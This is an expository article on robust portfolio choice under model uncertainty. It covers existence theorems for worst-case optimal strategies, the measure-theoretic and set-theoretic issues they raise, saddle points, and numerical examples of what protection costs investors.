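If losses have a known limit, data can bound expected utility from below. When utility always lies in a range of width R, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that expected utility is at most R√(log 20/(2n)) below the average over n independent observations. For γ = 3, starting wealth 1 and half of it in stock, utility lies between −2 and 0, and 10,000 observations give a margin of 0.024. With 90% in stock the margin is 0.61, which exceeds the 0.5 disutility of holding cash. With 99% in stock it is 61, and with all wealth in stock there is no finite margin.

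## When does a best worst-case strategy exist?

There may be no strategy that attains the highest worst-case score, only a sequence of strategies whose scores approach it. This problem comes from models that give an expected utility of plus infinity, not from scores of minus infinity. If the market offers no arbitrage and utility has an upper limit, a best strategy exists under mild conditions, however heavy the tails in the model set. Exponential utility and power utility with γ above 1, which produced most of the infinities so far, both have such a limit.

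### Why an upper limit on utility is enough

*Utility Maximization under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* (Nutz, 2013) proved that a best worst-case strategy exists for investors whose wealth must not fall below zero. The proof for one trading period has three steps.

The absence of arbitrage limits how much the investor can hold. Suppose wealth is 1,000. If the price can fall by 5 under one model and rise by 10 under another, the investor can buy at most 200 units and sell at most 100 short. With several assets, Nutz argues by contradiction. Suppose that admissible holdings h₁, h₂, … grew without limit, and divide each by its size. The rescaled holdings all have size 1, so a subsequence converges to some holding h of size 1. Since hₙ never loses more than the initial wealth w₀, the rescaled holding never loses more than w₀/|hₙ|, and h never loses at all. Once redundant positions are set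 aside, h must sometimes gain, which makes it an arbitrage. (For a model set, an arbitrage is a position that never loses under any model and has some chance of a gain under at least one.)

The next step is to show that the worst-case score is upper semicontinuous, meaning that if holdings hₙ converge to h, the score of h is at least as high as the limit of their scores. Rare large gains can violate this. If a payoff has utility n with probability 1/n, and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is 1 for every n. As n grows, the payoff converges to one that always has utility 0, so expected utility drops from 1 to 0 in the limit. If the utility is −n instead of n, expected utility rises from −1 to 0 in the limit, which is consistent with upper semicontinuity. By Fatou's lemma, when utility is bounded above, expected utility can jump up in the limit but never down. The same is then true of the worst-case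 score. Under any model P, the worst-case score of hₙ is at most the expected utility of hₙ, which in the limit is at most the expected utility of h. Since this holds for every P, the limit of the worst-case scores is at most the lowest expected utility of h over all P, which is the worst-case score of h.

Some sequence of holdings has worst-case scores that approach the supremum. These holdings are bounded, so a subsequence converges. By upper semicontinuity, the worst-case score of its limit is at least the supremum, so the limit is a best holding.

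The argument still works when some strategies score −∞. For the asset with tail index 0.8, expected utility was 0 with no holding and −∞ with any other. The function jumps up at zero, where it reaches its maximum. But the best strategy may be to hold only cash, as it is for an investor with exponential utility who considers every model in a relative-entropy ball around a normal distribution.

Nutz extends the result to any finite number of trading dates, provided that the utility function is concave and bounded above and that prices are never negative. The model set need not be dominated, so volatility can be uncertain.

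### How an infinite expected gain removes the optimum

Nutz recounts earlier work showing that with a single model, in discrete time and without arbitrage, a best strategy exists whenever the value of the problem is finite, even if utility has no upper limit. This is no longer true with a set of models, and he gives a counterexample for every strictly concave utility function without an upper limit.

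Take utility √W and initial wealth 1. The investor can trade two assets, a stock and a gamble, and considers two models plausible.

- In the ordinary model, the stock gains 2 or loses 1 with equal probability. The gamble gains or loses 1 with equal probability, independently of the stock.
- In the windfall model, the stock does not move. The gamble loses 1 with probability one half and otherwise gains an amount G whose square root has an infinite mean. A power law with tail index ½ has this property.

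Holding g units of the stock alone gives an expected utility of ½(√(1 − g) + √(1 + 2g)) in the ordinary model. This is highest at g = ½, where it equals ½(√0.5 + √2) ≈ 1.0607. In the windfall model, holding the stock doesn't change wealth, so expected utility is 1. The worst case at g = ½ is therefore 1.

Adding any positive amount of the gamble makes expected utility infinite in the windfall model, so that model no longer determines the worst case. The table shows the result for an investor who also holds half a unit of the stock.

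| Units of the gamble | Ordinary model | Windfall model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0472 | +∞ | 1.0472 |
| 0.1 | 1.0586 | +∞ | 1.0586 |
| 0.01 | 1.0606 | +∞ | 1.0606 |
| 0 | 1.0607 | 1 | 1 |

The worst case approaches 1.0607 as the holding shrinks, then drops to 1 when the holding reaches zero. No strategy attains 1.0607. In the ordinary model the gamble adds risk without any expected gain, so the investor wants the smallest possible positive holding. The investor cannot sell the gamble short, because its price can rise without limit and a large enough rise would bankrupt the seller.

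The lack of an optimal strategy makes almost no difference to the investor, since a position of a thousandth of a unit comes within a millionth of the supremum. That position is still odd advice, because its high score comes entirely from gains that almost never happen. If G is at least 1 and has tail index ½, this strategy leaves the investor with wealth below 1.1 in 95% of cases under the windfall model.

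Nutz shows that a best strategy exists for one trading period by assuming that E_P[U⁺(W)] is finite for every admissible holding and every model P. The bound can differ between models. For a logarithmic investor, any power law in prices meets the condition. For power utility with γ below 1, the upper-tail index must exceed 1 − γ in every model. For instance, if G has tail index 1 instead of ½, a best strategy exists, which is to hold about half a unit of the stock and 0.056 units of the gamble. Its worst-case score is 1.0600, and both models give it the same expected utility.

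The counterexample needs two assets. With one risky asset and a utility function that is finite at zero wealth, Nutz shows that a best worst-case strategy exists whenever the value is finite. If a model gives infinite expected utility to one long position, it does so for every long position. As a long position shrinks, such a model can affect the worst case only when the holding reaches zero, where every model gives the same expected utility because the investor holds only cash.

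An infinite expectation can also remove the limit on holdings. In an example from Carassus and Ferhoune, utility is 1 − exp(−W) plus a bonus exp(exp(Z)), where Z is the change in the price of the only risky asset. The bonus does not depend on the investor's holding. One model makes Z a standard normal variable, and the other makes it 1 for certain. Large positions are risky under the normal model, but the bonus has an infinite mean there, so expected utility is +∞ for every holding and the model never determines the worst case. The worst case always comes from the model with the certain gain, where holding more of the asset always increases expected utility. With initial wealth 1, the worst-case expected utility rises towards 16.15 without reaching it, so no holding is best.

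Where a best strategy exists, it need not be unique, even if U is strictly concave. Suppose only the stock is available in the first example. Every holding between 0 and 8/9 of a unit then has a worst-case score of 1, because the stock does not move in the windfall model. Half a unit is better than cash in the ordinary model and equally good in the windfall model, but both have the same worst-case score.

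### Several trading dates

With more than one date, later holdings depend on what the investor has learned, so they are random variables. Unlike a bounded sequence of numbers, a bounded sequence of random variables may have no convergent subsequence.

Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues get around this by taking strategies whose scores approach the supremum and forming weighted averages of them that do converge. Because utility is concave, each average scores at least as high as the worst strategy in it, so their scores approach the supremum too. The method needs a single notion of convergence that works for every model, which their framework has because all the price processes are defined on one probability space.

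One arbitrage-free price process S* gives a bound on the holdings. At each date there are positive numbers β and κ, which may depend on current information, such that any position loses at least β per unit of its size with probability at least κ. An investor who must stay solvent can therefore hold at most w₀/β in the first period. In later periods, the limit is the sum of w₀ and the largest possible gain from earlier trades, divided by the current β.

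An investor who may go into debt has no such limit, so the argument is less direct. If utility is bounded above, a strategy with a nearly optimal score cannot have a large expected disutility under S*. Its expected loss is then bounded too, because concave utility falls at least as fast as some straight line. Without arbitrage, the probabilities can also be reweighted so that S* becomes a fair game. Expected gains and losses balance under those weights, so a bound on losses gives a bound on gains, and together they give a bound on holdings.

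The table sets out the four existence theorems of Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues. All of them assume that U is concave.

| Wealth | Utility | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Has an upper limit | One process is free of arbitrage, and the others move only in directions in which it can move |
| Never negative | No upper limit | The same; also, price changes under every process have finite moments of all orders, and so does 1/β for the arbitrage-free process |
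| Any | Has an upper limit | As in the first row |
| Any | No upper limit | Every process meets the condition in the first row; utility grows no faster than a power of wealth below 1; price changes, 1/β and 1/κ have finite moments of all orders under every process |

When utility has an upper limit, the theorems place no restriction on tails. When it has none, the conditions exclude every power law in price changes, since a power law with index α has infinite moments from order α upwards. This is stricter than necessary, because the asset with tail index 3 fails the condition in the last row, yet the investor with linear disutility had a best holding of about 1.5 units. Carassus and Ferhoune note that similar conditions in their own theorem could be relaxed to finite moments up to some sufficiently high order, but that this would complicate the bookkeeping.

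### Debt between trading dates

For investors who must stay solvent, Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues require non-negative wealth at every date. If they required it only at the final date, their existence theorems would still hold, but the value of the problem could change.

In their example, an investor with wealth 1 and utility min(√W, 2) trades over two periods and considers three price processes.

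| Process | First price change | Second price change |
|---|---|---|
| A | −½ or 4, equally likely | −½ or ½, equally likely |
| B | X, drawn from a standard normal distribution | 3 − X |
| C | 3 | 0 |

If the investor holds one unit throughout, final wealth is 4 under B and C, which has utility 2. Under A, final wealth is 0, 1, 4.5 or 5.5 with equal probability, and the utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 2. Their average, 5/4, is the worst-case score.

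Under process B, however, this investor is in debt after the first period whenever X is below −1 (a 16% probability). If the rules forbid debt at that date, the investor cannot take any position in the first period, long or short, because X can be any number. The investor then gains nothing under process C, whose only gain comes in the first period, so the score can be no higher than 1, which holding cash achieves. The rule lowers the value from at least 5/4 to 1, even though every strategy it newly forbids would have ended without debt under all three processes.

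The two rules allow the same strategies for a process without arbitrage. An investor who is in debt but certain to end with at least zero must be certain of a trading gain from that point on, and such a gain is an arbitrage. Processes B and C have arbitrage, which the theorems permit because process A has none.

The example would fail on a space of price paths because the set as a whole would violate the no-arbitrage condition. A first change other than −½, 3 or 4 would reveal that B is the right process, and the investor could then profit without risk from the known second change. Blanchard and Carassus (2016), in *Multiple-priors Optimal Investment in Discrete Time for Unbounded Utility Function*, prove that when the no-arbitrage condition holds, an investor who is solvent at the end under every model was also solvent at every earlier date.

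### Unbounded utility on a space of price paths

In their main result, Blanchard and Carassus extend Nutz's theorem to utility functions without an upper limit, such as the logarithm, for investors who must stay solvent. Instead of limiting utility, they assume that the same finite number bounds E_P[U⁺(W)] for every model P and every strategy that starts with wealth 1 and stays solvent under P. This assumption excludes the windfall model and prevents the undefined case ∞ − ∞.

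The assumption is hard to check directly because it concerns every strategy at once. Blanchard and Carassus therefore give conditions on the market that imply it. Every model must be free of arbitrage, and price changes and 1/α must have moments of every order that are bounded across the set. The quantity α measures how far the market is from arbitrage, in that any position has a probability of at least α of losing at least α per unit. If α can be close to zero, some positions carry almost no risk of loss, and an investor can take very large ones and stay solvent. Even moderate price changes can then produce heavy-tailed wealth.

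Carassus and Ferhoune also allow debt. The investor can then scale up any position, so the utility function has to make very large positions unattractive. Suppose the utility of wealth W is W for gains and 2W for losses, and a bet wins 3 or loses 1 at even odds. Staking h times as much gives an expected utility of h/2, so the investor always wants a larger stake. Carassus and Ferhoune rule this out with a condition on asymptotic elasticity, the ratio of marginal to average utility at extreme wealth. In discrete time, it is enough for this ratio to be below 1 for large gains or above 1 for large losses. Roughly, this means that utility grows more slowly than a straight line for large gains or falls faster than one for large losses. The function with linear disutility and square-root gains meets the condition because its ratio for large gains is ½.

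They also assume that the single-model problem has a finite value under each model in a certain subset. The models in this subset are free of arbitrage and allow prices to move in every direction that the whole set does. The example with the bonus shows why a finite value for the robust problem would not be enough. Under these and some further conditions, they construct a strategy that is optimal at each date given the wealth accumulated so far. This strategy solves the whole problem if its expected disutility is finite under every model. They then identify a broad class of utility functions and markets for which this always holds.

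### Why set theory enters

When volatility is uncertain, there is no single probability on the space of price paths under which to take limits, so the averaging method cannot be used. Nutz, Blanchard and Carassus, and Carassus and Ferhoune instead work backwards from the last date. In every possible state of the market, they find the best holding for one period, then use its worst-case expected utility as the utility function for the period before.

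The difficulty is to make sure this score can be averaged. The lowest expected utility over all models is below some number c in the states where at least one model gives a value below c. These states form the projection of the set of state-model pairs that give such a value. The projection of a well-behaved (Borel) set need not be Borel, but it is always analytic, and every probability measure can assign a probability to an analytic set.

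Choosing the best holding requires another projection, to find the states in which some holding has a lowest value above c. The region we project now comes from complements of analytic sets, which need not be analytic. The axioms of ordinary set theory (Zermelo–Fraenkel with the axiom of choice, or ZFC) are not enough to prove that every projection of such a set has a well-defined probability.

Nutz avoids the second projection by considering only holdings that are rational numbers. There are countably many of these, so taking the supremum over them preserves measurability. The supremum is the same as over all holdings, because a concave score is continuous inside its domain. Blanchard and Carassus later found a small error in a lemma that Nutz uses to establish measurability. The lemma needs an additional assumption, such as convexity, which holds here because the negative of a concave utility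 is convex.

### Model sets that do not split into periods

Working backwards also requires the model set to be time-consistent, meaning that any model for the first period can be followed by any model for the second. Many natural sets lack this property. Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues give an example with two price processes, each of which adds a drift to the toss of a fair coin. The drifts in the two periods are 0.1 and 0.3 under one process, and 0.2 and 0.5 under the other. A time-consistent set would also have to contain a process with drift 0.1 and then 0.5, which the investor considers impossible.

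Their averaging method does not need time-consistency, but their framework is awkward for other sets of models. Suppose the price moves up or down by a fixed amount and the investor does not know the probability of a rise. To represent every possible probability on one probability space, the framework needs a continuous random draw in each period that the investor can see, whereas a real investor sees only whether the price rose or fell.

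*Robust expected utility maximization with medial limits* (Bartl, Cheridito and Kupper, 2018) proves that a best worst-case strategy exists on a space of price paths, without requiring the set of models to be time-consistent. The set can be, for example, a Wasserstein ball around a distribution of whole price paths. The theorem assumes one risky asset and a utility function that is bounded above and falls faster than any straight line as debts grow. For each model in the set, the set must also contain an arbitrage-free model that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the first.

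Bartl and colleagues use a medial limit to extract an optimal strategy from a sequence of nearly optimal ones. A medial limit assigns a value to every bounded sequence of numbers, even one such as 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which has no ordinary limit. The value always lies between the lowest and highest values that the sequence keeps returning to. Applying the medial limit state by state to a sequence of measurable functions gives a measurable function whose expectation equals the medial limit of their expectations. An investor with an undominated model set needs this to hold under every probability measure at once, and it does.

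ZFC alone cannot prove that medial limits exist. They exist if one also assumes the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Martin's axiom, a weaker assumption, is also enough.

### Utility that is not concave

Experiments suggest that many people seek risk when facing losses and avoid it when facing gains, which gives an S-shaped utility function. Without concavity, even a single model with small, bounded price changes can have no best strategy. In a simplified version of an example from Carassus and Ferhoune, utility is 1 if wealth is positive and equals wealth otherwise, and the investor starts with nothing. Staking h on a fair coin gives an expected utility of ½ − h/2, which approaches ½ as h shrinks, but staking nothing gives 0. No stake is best because utility jumps at zero. If zero wealth also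 had utility 1, the function would be upper semicontinuous and staking nothing would be best.

Carassus and Ferhoune prove that with several trading dates, upper semicontinuity can replace concavity if conditions on elasticity, arbitrage and moments hold. For a utility function with downward gaps like the one above, they construct a strategy whose shortfall from the supremum is at most the expected size of the jump at final wealth under the least favourable model.

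Carassus and Ferhoune take the supremum over all holdings, not just rational ones, because the score may be much higher at one particular holding than at any nearby. This supremum involves projecting sets, and each trading date adds further projections. Sets obtained by repeating projections and complements finitely many times are called projective sets. Carassus and Ferhoune assume the axiom of projective determinacy, which implies that every projective set has a well-defined probability and that one can choose near-optimal holdings in a measurable way.

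Projective determinacy is an axiom about games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a given set. In a game that ends after finitely many moves, one of the players always has a winning strategy. The axiom extends this to infinite games whose winning set is projective. It cannot be proved in ZFC, and whether it can be refuted in ZFC is an open problem. Set theorists find it plausible partly because it follows from many apparently unrelated principles, including the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a type of extremely large infinite number.

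An investor can choose a portfolio without taking a position on the extra axioms. If prices can take only finitely many values, as in any computer calculation, every function of the price path is measurable and the difficulty disappears. The axioms matter for theorems that cover all model sets of a given kind. They are only sufficient conditions, so an optimum may well exist without them. A proof within ZFC would show that they are unnecessary, but neither Bartl and colleagues nor Carassus and Ferhoune give one at this level of generality.

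### Continuous trading

When the investor can trade at every instant, it is easier to prove that a best worst-case strategy exists if there are transaction costs. Chau and Rásonyi consider an investor who buys at the price S and sells at (1 − λ)S, where λ is a fixed proportional cost. The price process may depend on unknown parameters, including volatility, and the set of possible parameter values can be any set.

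Transaction costs limit how much the investor can trade. Chau and Rásonyi use a shadow price that always lies strictly between the selling and buying prices and is a fair game after a suitable reweighting of the probabilities. Relative to this price, every trade loses money. If the investor must stay solvent, both the expected losses from trading and the expected amount of trading are bounded. Averages of nearly optimal strategies then converge, much as in discrete time.

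For solvent investors whose utility has an upper limit, a best strategy exists if at least one model in the set has such a shadow price. If utility has no upper limit, every model must have one for each cost level below λ, and a further condition ensures that each model's own problem has a finite value. The theorem assumes continuous price paths, but an extension from 2022 allows jumps.

Without trading costs, the central step of the argument fails because a limit on final wealth no longer limits trading. An investor could hold enormous positions for very short periods and still end with moderate wealth. Chau and Rásonyi conclude that their techniques do not seem to apply. Existence results for continuous trading without costs cover narrower cases, such as Neufeld and Nutz's result for investors with logarithmic or power utility when prices follow Lévy processes.

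Some questions also remain open in discrete time. Nutz doubts that there is a condition for unbounded utility that is both sharp and verifiable when there are several trading dates. Rásonyi and Meireles-Rodrigues do not know whether, in their framework, the absence of arbitrage across the whole set implies that some single process is arbitrage-free. They also do not settle whether there is always a least favourable price process whose ordinary utility problem is equivalent to the robust one.

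## What does a robust strategy hold, and what does protection cost?

A robust investor often holds what an ordinary investor would hold under a single pessimistic model. In the standard continuous-time market, that model gives stocks the lowest expected return the investor considers plausible. The resulting position can be zero or a small fraction of the ordinary investor's, and the robust investor gives up growth if the pessimistic model is wrong.

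### Saddle points

A saddle point is a strategy φ* and a model P* that are best replies to each other:

E_P*[U(W^φ)] ≤ E_P*[U(W^φ*)] ≤ E_P[U(W^φ*)]

for every strategy φ and every model P in the set. The left inequality means that φ* is the best strategy for someone who believes P*. The right one means that no model in the set is worse than P* for someone who follows φ*. The worst-case score of φ* is therefore its score under P*. No other strategy has a higher worst-case score, because every other strategy does at most as well under P* alone. Someone who finds a saddle point has turned the robust problem into an ordinary one with P*, the least favourable model, as the only model.

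In the betting example with win probabilities of 0.60 and 0.52, the saddle point is a stake of 0.04 and the probability 0.52. With 0.60 and 0.48 there is no saddle point, because the robust stake of zero is not the best reply to either model. If the set also includes all mixtures of the two models, there is a saddle point at a stake of zero and the probability 0.50. This is why theorems about saddle points usually assume a convex model set.

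### One worst model for every utility function

The least favourable model can depend on the utility function. *Optimal investments for robust utility functionals in complete market models* (Schied, 2003) gives conditions under which the same model is least favourable for every risk-averse investor. The market must be complete, so investors can produce any payoff by trading and there is exactly one pricing measure P̂, a probability under which every asset's price equals its expected payoff. The model set must also be dominated, which in continuous time normally excludes uncertain volatility.

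For a model Q₀ in the set, let Y = dP̂/dQ₀. This ratio shows how expensive wealth is in each outcome compared with the outcome's probability. Schied calls Q₀ least favourable if

Q₀(Y ≤ t) ≤ Q(Y ≤ t)

for every number t and every model Q in the set, so that cheap outcomes are as unlikely under Q₀ as the set allows. An investor who believes Q₀ buys more wealth in the outcomes where wealth is cheap. Terminal wealth is then a decreasing function of Y, whatever the investor's concave utility function. Since Q₀ makes the cheap outcomes least likely, no other model gives this strategy a lower expected utility, and the two form a saddle point.

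For the bet at even odds, the pricing measure gives winning and losing equal probability. If the win probability is 0.52, Y is 0.96 after a win and 1.04 after a loss, so a payout on a win costs less relative to its probability than a payout on a loss. Since 0.52 is also the lowest win probability in the set, every risk-averse bettor should bet as if it were the true one. Schied proves a similar result for the Black–Scholes market when volatility is a known function of time and the expected return can move unpredictably within a range. With one stock, the least favourable expected return is always the one in the range nearest the safe rate.

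Schied also shows that Q₀ is the model closest to the pricing measure under every F-divergence, which is a demanding condition. Suppose there are three outcomes, and a unit of wealth costs one third in each. The set contains model A, with probabilities 60%, 20% and 20%, model B, with 46%, 46% and 8%, and all their mixtures. The least favourable mixture gives A a weight of about 60% for a logarithmic investor and about 45% for one with utility √W. No single model is therefore least favourable for both investors, although each has a saddle point.

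A theorem by the statisticians Peter Huber and Volker Strassen identifies many sets that do have a common worst model. Write H(A) for the highest probability that any model in the set gives to an event A. Besides some technical conditions, the theorem requires that

H(A or B) + H(A and B) ≤ H(A) + H(B)

for all events A and B. One such set contains every model that makes no event more than, say, twice as likely as the reference model does. It also keeps expected disutility finite, because no model in it can more than double the reference value. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: the set of models with an uncertain expected return violates it, yet has a common worst model.

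### When a worst model does not give the strategy

Some sets contain no worst model. In the Wasserstein ball of order 1 around a power-law model, for example, moving a smaller amount of probability further out always lowered the score slightly more. A best strategy can still exist, but it is not optimal for any single model in the set.

Even when a least favourable model exists, a strategy that is optimal under it may be a poor robust choice. The earlier investor has utility √W and wealth 1, and the stock gains 2 or loses 1 in the first model and does not move in the second. The second model is a least favourable one, and every holding is optimal under it, with expected utility 1. But holding one unit gives expected utility of only 0.87 under the first. Schied avoids this problem by requiring the least favourable measure to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability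 under the pricing measure.

A minimax theorem is also not enough by itself, because it proves that sup inf equals inf sup without giving the strategy or the worst model, as Sass and Westphal (2021) point out in *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence*. They first solve the easier problem, in which the investor knows the model before trading, and then check that its solution is a saddle point.

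### The price of protection in one market

The logarithmic investor again trades continuously in the Black–Scholes market, with a safe rate of zero and a volatility σ of 20%. With a share π of wealth in a stock whose expected return is μ, log wealth grows on average at πμ − π²σ²/2 a year. The share μ/σ² maximises this rate. If the investor is sure that μ is 8%, the best share is 2 and log wealth grows on average at 8% a year.

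Suppose the investor thinks μ may lie anywhere from 2% to 14%. For any positive share, the worst case is μ = 2%, and the best share for that μ is 0.5, so these two values form the saddle point. By Schied's result, the worst case would be no worse if μ varied over time within the range.

| Share in stock | Growth if μ = 2% | Growth if μ = 8% | Growth if μ = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4% | 8% | 20% |
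| 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

Protection lowers growth by 4.5 percentage points a year if the central estimate of 8% for the expected return is right, and raises it by 4.5 points if the true expected return is 2%. The robust share gives higher growth than the ordinary one whenever the expected return is below 5%.

Both differences equal d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance from the central estimate to the lower end of the range, as long as the lower end is not below zero. A little protection therefore reduces growth only slightly. Allowing for an error of one percentage point lowers growth by 0.125 points a year, while allowing for six lowers it by 36 times as much.

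The cost looks larger when measured in money. Starting from 100, holding the ordinary share for ten years is worth as much to the investor as a sure 223 if the expected return is 8%, while holding the robust share is worth 142, so protection costs 81. If the expected return is 2%, the ordinary share is worth 67 and the robust share 105, so protection gains 38. Sass and Westphal prove a general version of this result for investors who must keep a fixed share of wealth in risky assets. Measured in sure amounts, the cost of protection when the central estimate is right is always at least as large as the gain when the worst case is right.

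The robust share guarantees only an average, so an investor who holds it can still lose money. With an expected return of 2%, an investor who holds 0.5 has a 44% chance of ending the ten years with less than they started with, compared with 62% for an investor who holds 2.

### When the best position is zero

If the range of expected returns includes the safe rate, the robust investor holds no stock. With a range from −2% to 18%, the worst case for a buyer is −2% and the worst case for a short seller is 18%, so either position lowers worst-case growth. For several stocks and logarithmic or power utility, Sass and Westphal prove that holding only the safe asset is optimal if the set includes the model in which every stock's expected return equals the safe rate.

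Aboussalah determines when investors stop holding risky assets for a relative-entropy ball in a market with one trading period and finitely many outcomes. They hold none exactly when the ball's radius is at least the smallest relative entropy of any pricing measure with respect to the reference model. This threshold is the same for every smooth, strictly increasing and strictly concave utility function.

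At or above the threshold, the ball contains a model that makes every position a fair bet, like the fair coin in the betting example. Below the threshold, some position has a positive expected gain under every model in the ball. Halving that position halves its expected gain but cuts the utility lost to risk to about a quarter, so a small enough position is worth holding.

The second half of this argument fails when losses are unbounded. For the exponential investor whose asset's gains are normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 20, the smallest relative entropy of a pricing measure is 5²/(2·20²), or about 0.031. But this investor stops trading at any positive radius, because the ball then contains heavy-tailed models. Each of these models is least favourable, and the best reply to it is to hold nothing, even though the asset's expected gain under it may still be close to 5 per unit.

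If a computer replaces the normal distribution with a finite list of possible gains, the threshold of about 0.031 reappears. But the best holding below the threshold shrinks towards zero as the largest loss in the list grows.

The logarithmic investor in the Black–Scholes market has no such trouble, and Aboussalah relates the size of the set to the length of the data record. If the range extends z standard errors either side of the estimated return, and the estimate is τ standard errors above the safe rate, the robust investor holds the same share as an investor without doubts whose relative risk aversion is

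γ = τ/(τ − z).

If τ is no larger than z, the robust investor holds nothing. The next table applies this to an estimated return of 8%, a volatility of 20% and a 95% confidence interval.

| Years of data | Range for the expected return | Robust share | Guaranteed growth | Growth if μ = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% to 16% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 43 | 2% to 14% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 4.1% to 11.9% | 1.02 | 2.1% | 6.1% |
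| 400 | 6.0% to 10.0% | 1.51 | 4.6% | 7.5% |

Forty-three years of data would therefore justify the range from 2% to 14%, which makes a logarithmic investor act as if γ were 4. Aboussalah applies the formula to US stock returns from 1926 to 2026 and gets a γ of 1.76, or 1.86 after allowing for correlation between successive returns. If the ratio of average excess return to volatility were the same but the data covered 18.66 years or less, the robust investor would hold no stock.

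Doubt and risk aversion are interchangeable only within a given market. Suppose a second stock, independent of the first, has the same volatility and a known expected return of 8%. A logarithmic investor who doubts only the first stock holds 0.5 times wealth in the first and 2 times wealth in the second, while an investor with γ = 4 and no doubts holds 0.5 times wealth in each.

The no-trade result also assumes that investors know the interest rate on the safe asset. Sass and Westphal cite work by Qian Lin and Frank Riedel in which investors who are highly uncertain about interest rates put all their money in risky assets.

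### Uncertain volatility and jumps

Neufeld and Nutz solve the problem for logarithmic and power utility when the expected return, the volatility and the jumps are all uncertain. Each can change over time in unpredictable ways, as long as the combination stays in a given convex set. For one stock and logarithmic utility, if b is the expected return including jumps and F gives the rate at which jumps of each size z arrive, a share π produces average growth of

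πb − π²σ²/2 + ∫ [log(1 + πz) − πz] F(dz).

The last term is never positive, so for a given expected return, jumps reduce growth. For each share, the investor finds the lowest value of this expression over the set, then chooses the share whose lowest value is highest. Keeping that share constant is optimal even among strategies that respond to past prices.

If the set is also compact, a least favourable model exists, and its expected return, volatility and jump rate are constant. An adversary would gain nothing by varying them. In option pricing, by contrast, the worst volatility can depend on the path of prices. The least favourable model need not be unique. For example, if no model in the set gives the stock a positive expected return and the investor cannot sell short, the investor holds no stock, and every model with constant parameters is least favourable.

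The next table applies their formula to an investor who cannot sell short. Each row adds one doubt to those in the row above.

| Doubt added | Worst value | Share in stock | Guaranteed growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.00 | 8.0% |
| Volatility, 20% to 25% | 25% | 1.28 | 5.1% |
| Expected return, 4% to 8% | 4% | 0.64 | 1.3% |
| Crashes of 50%, up to once in 25 years | once in 25 years | 0.53 | 1.1% |

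Crashes make little difference in the last row because the 4% expected return already includes the losses they cause. If those losses were instead subtracted from the 4%, the expected return would fall to 2% and the share to 0.27. Much of the effect of crashes therefore comes from what the investor assumes about average returns, which are hard to estimate even without crashes.

### Equal weights

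Some investors, such as certain mutual funds, cannot shift their wealth into the safe asset. Sass and Westphal consider an investor who must keep a fixed total share of wealth in several risky assets, whose volatilities and correlations are known. The vector of expected returns can lie anywhere in a ball of radius κ around an estimate.

For a portfolio with shares π, the worst vector in the ball lowers the expected return by κ|π|, where |π| is the length of π. As κ grows, this penalty outweighs everything else, so the robust portfolio approaches the one with the smallest |π|. For a given total, that is the portfolio with equal shares, whatever the volatilities and estimated returns.

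Suppose two uncorrelated assets have the same estimated return but volatilities of 20% and 40%. A logarithmic investor who must be fully invested puts 80% in the less volatile asset when κ is zero. That share falls to 68% when κ is 5%, 63% when it is 10%, and 54% when it is 50%. More risk-averse investors move towards equal weights more slowly as κ rises, because they care more about the difference in volatility. When κ is 10%, an investor with γ = 5 still holds 74% in the less volatile asset.

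The limiting portfolio depends on the shape of the set. If the investor is surer about some assets than others, the ball becomes an ellipsoid and the limiting weights are no longer equal. When the ellipsoid has the same shape as the covariance matrix of returns, the limit is the portfolio with the lowest variance. If κ is infinite, so that any expected return is possible, every strategy has a worst-case expected utility of −∞ for γ of 1 or more, and the criterion gives no reason to choose equal weights over any other strategy.

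Sass and Westphal also describe an investor who knows the average expected return across the assets but nothing about the differences between them. Equal weights are exactly optimal for this investor. For γ of 1 or more, any other constant weights have a worst-case expected utility of −∞, because models in the set can give the overweighted assets arbitrarily low expected returns.

This only weakly supports equal weighting as a general rule, because an investor with so much doubt would prefer to hold no risky assets. Equal weights are best only if the investor is required to hold risky assets.

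### Doubts about jumps

*Tail Risk and Robust Portfolio Decisions* examines diversification as well as the cost of underestimating the tail of jumps. Investors who fear extreme jumps diversify less, and a heavier tail strengthens this effect. In *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Uncertain Jump Risks*, the same three researchers, Jin, Luo and Zeng (2017), fitted a related model with normally distributed log-jumps to monthly returns on ten developed and ten emerging stock markets between 1993 and early 2016. In the developed group, all ten markets jump together about once every 14 months, and the average jump factor, before scaling for each market, is about −12%.

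Their investor has γ = 5 and penalises alternative models by relative entropy instead of fixing a set of models. The table shows the cost of ignoring uncertainty about jumps if the worst-case jumps are the true ones. This cost is the fraction of initial wealth the investor would give up to switch to the robust portfolio at the start of a 20-year period.

| Aversion to ambiguity | Developed markets | Emerging markets |
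|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 17% |
| 50 | 28% | 79% |
| 100 | 66% | 96% |

The losses are larger in emerging markets because jump sizes vary more there. If the standard deviation of jump sizes fell from about 20% to 6%, the 96% loss would shrink to 53%. Even at the highest level in the table, the worst case has jumps arriving only 46% more often than estimated for developed markets and 23% more often for emerging ones, with a shift towards larger falls. The table shows only the benefit of robustness, not what the robust portfolio loses if the estimated model is right.

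Doubt about jumps reduces the investor's exposure to them but leaves large long and short positions. In developed markets, an ambiguity aversion of 200 cuts exposure to the common jump from 0.47 to 0.02, and net investment in the ten markets falls from 25% of wealth to −20%. The investor still sells UK stocks short by 127% of wealth, compared with 133% without doubts, and long and short positions together add up to more than five times wealth. These positions come from estimated average returns, which the investor does not doubt, and a robust strategy protects only against errors that the investor has allowed for.

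Some methods outside the worst-case approach also lead to more cautious portfolios. Kan and Lassance (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Fat Tails and Parameter Uncertainty*, study rules that combine estimated portfolios with the safe asset. They conclude that when returns have fat tails, investors should hold more of the safe asset than they would under such rules based on normal returns.

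### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

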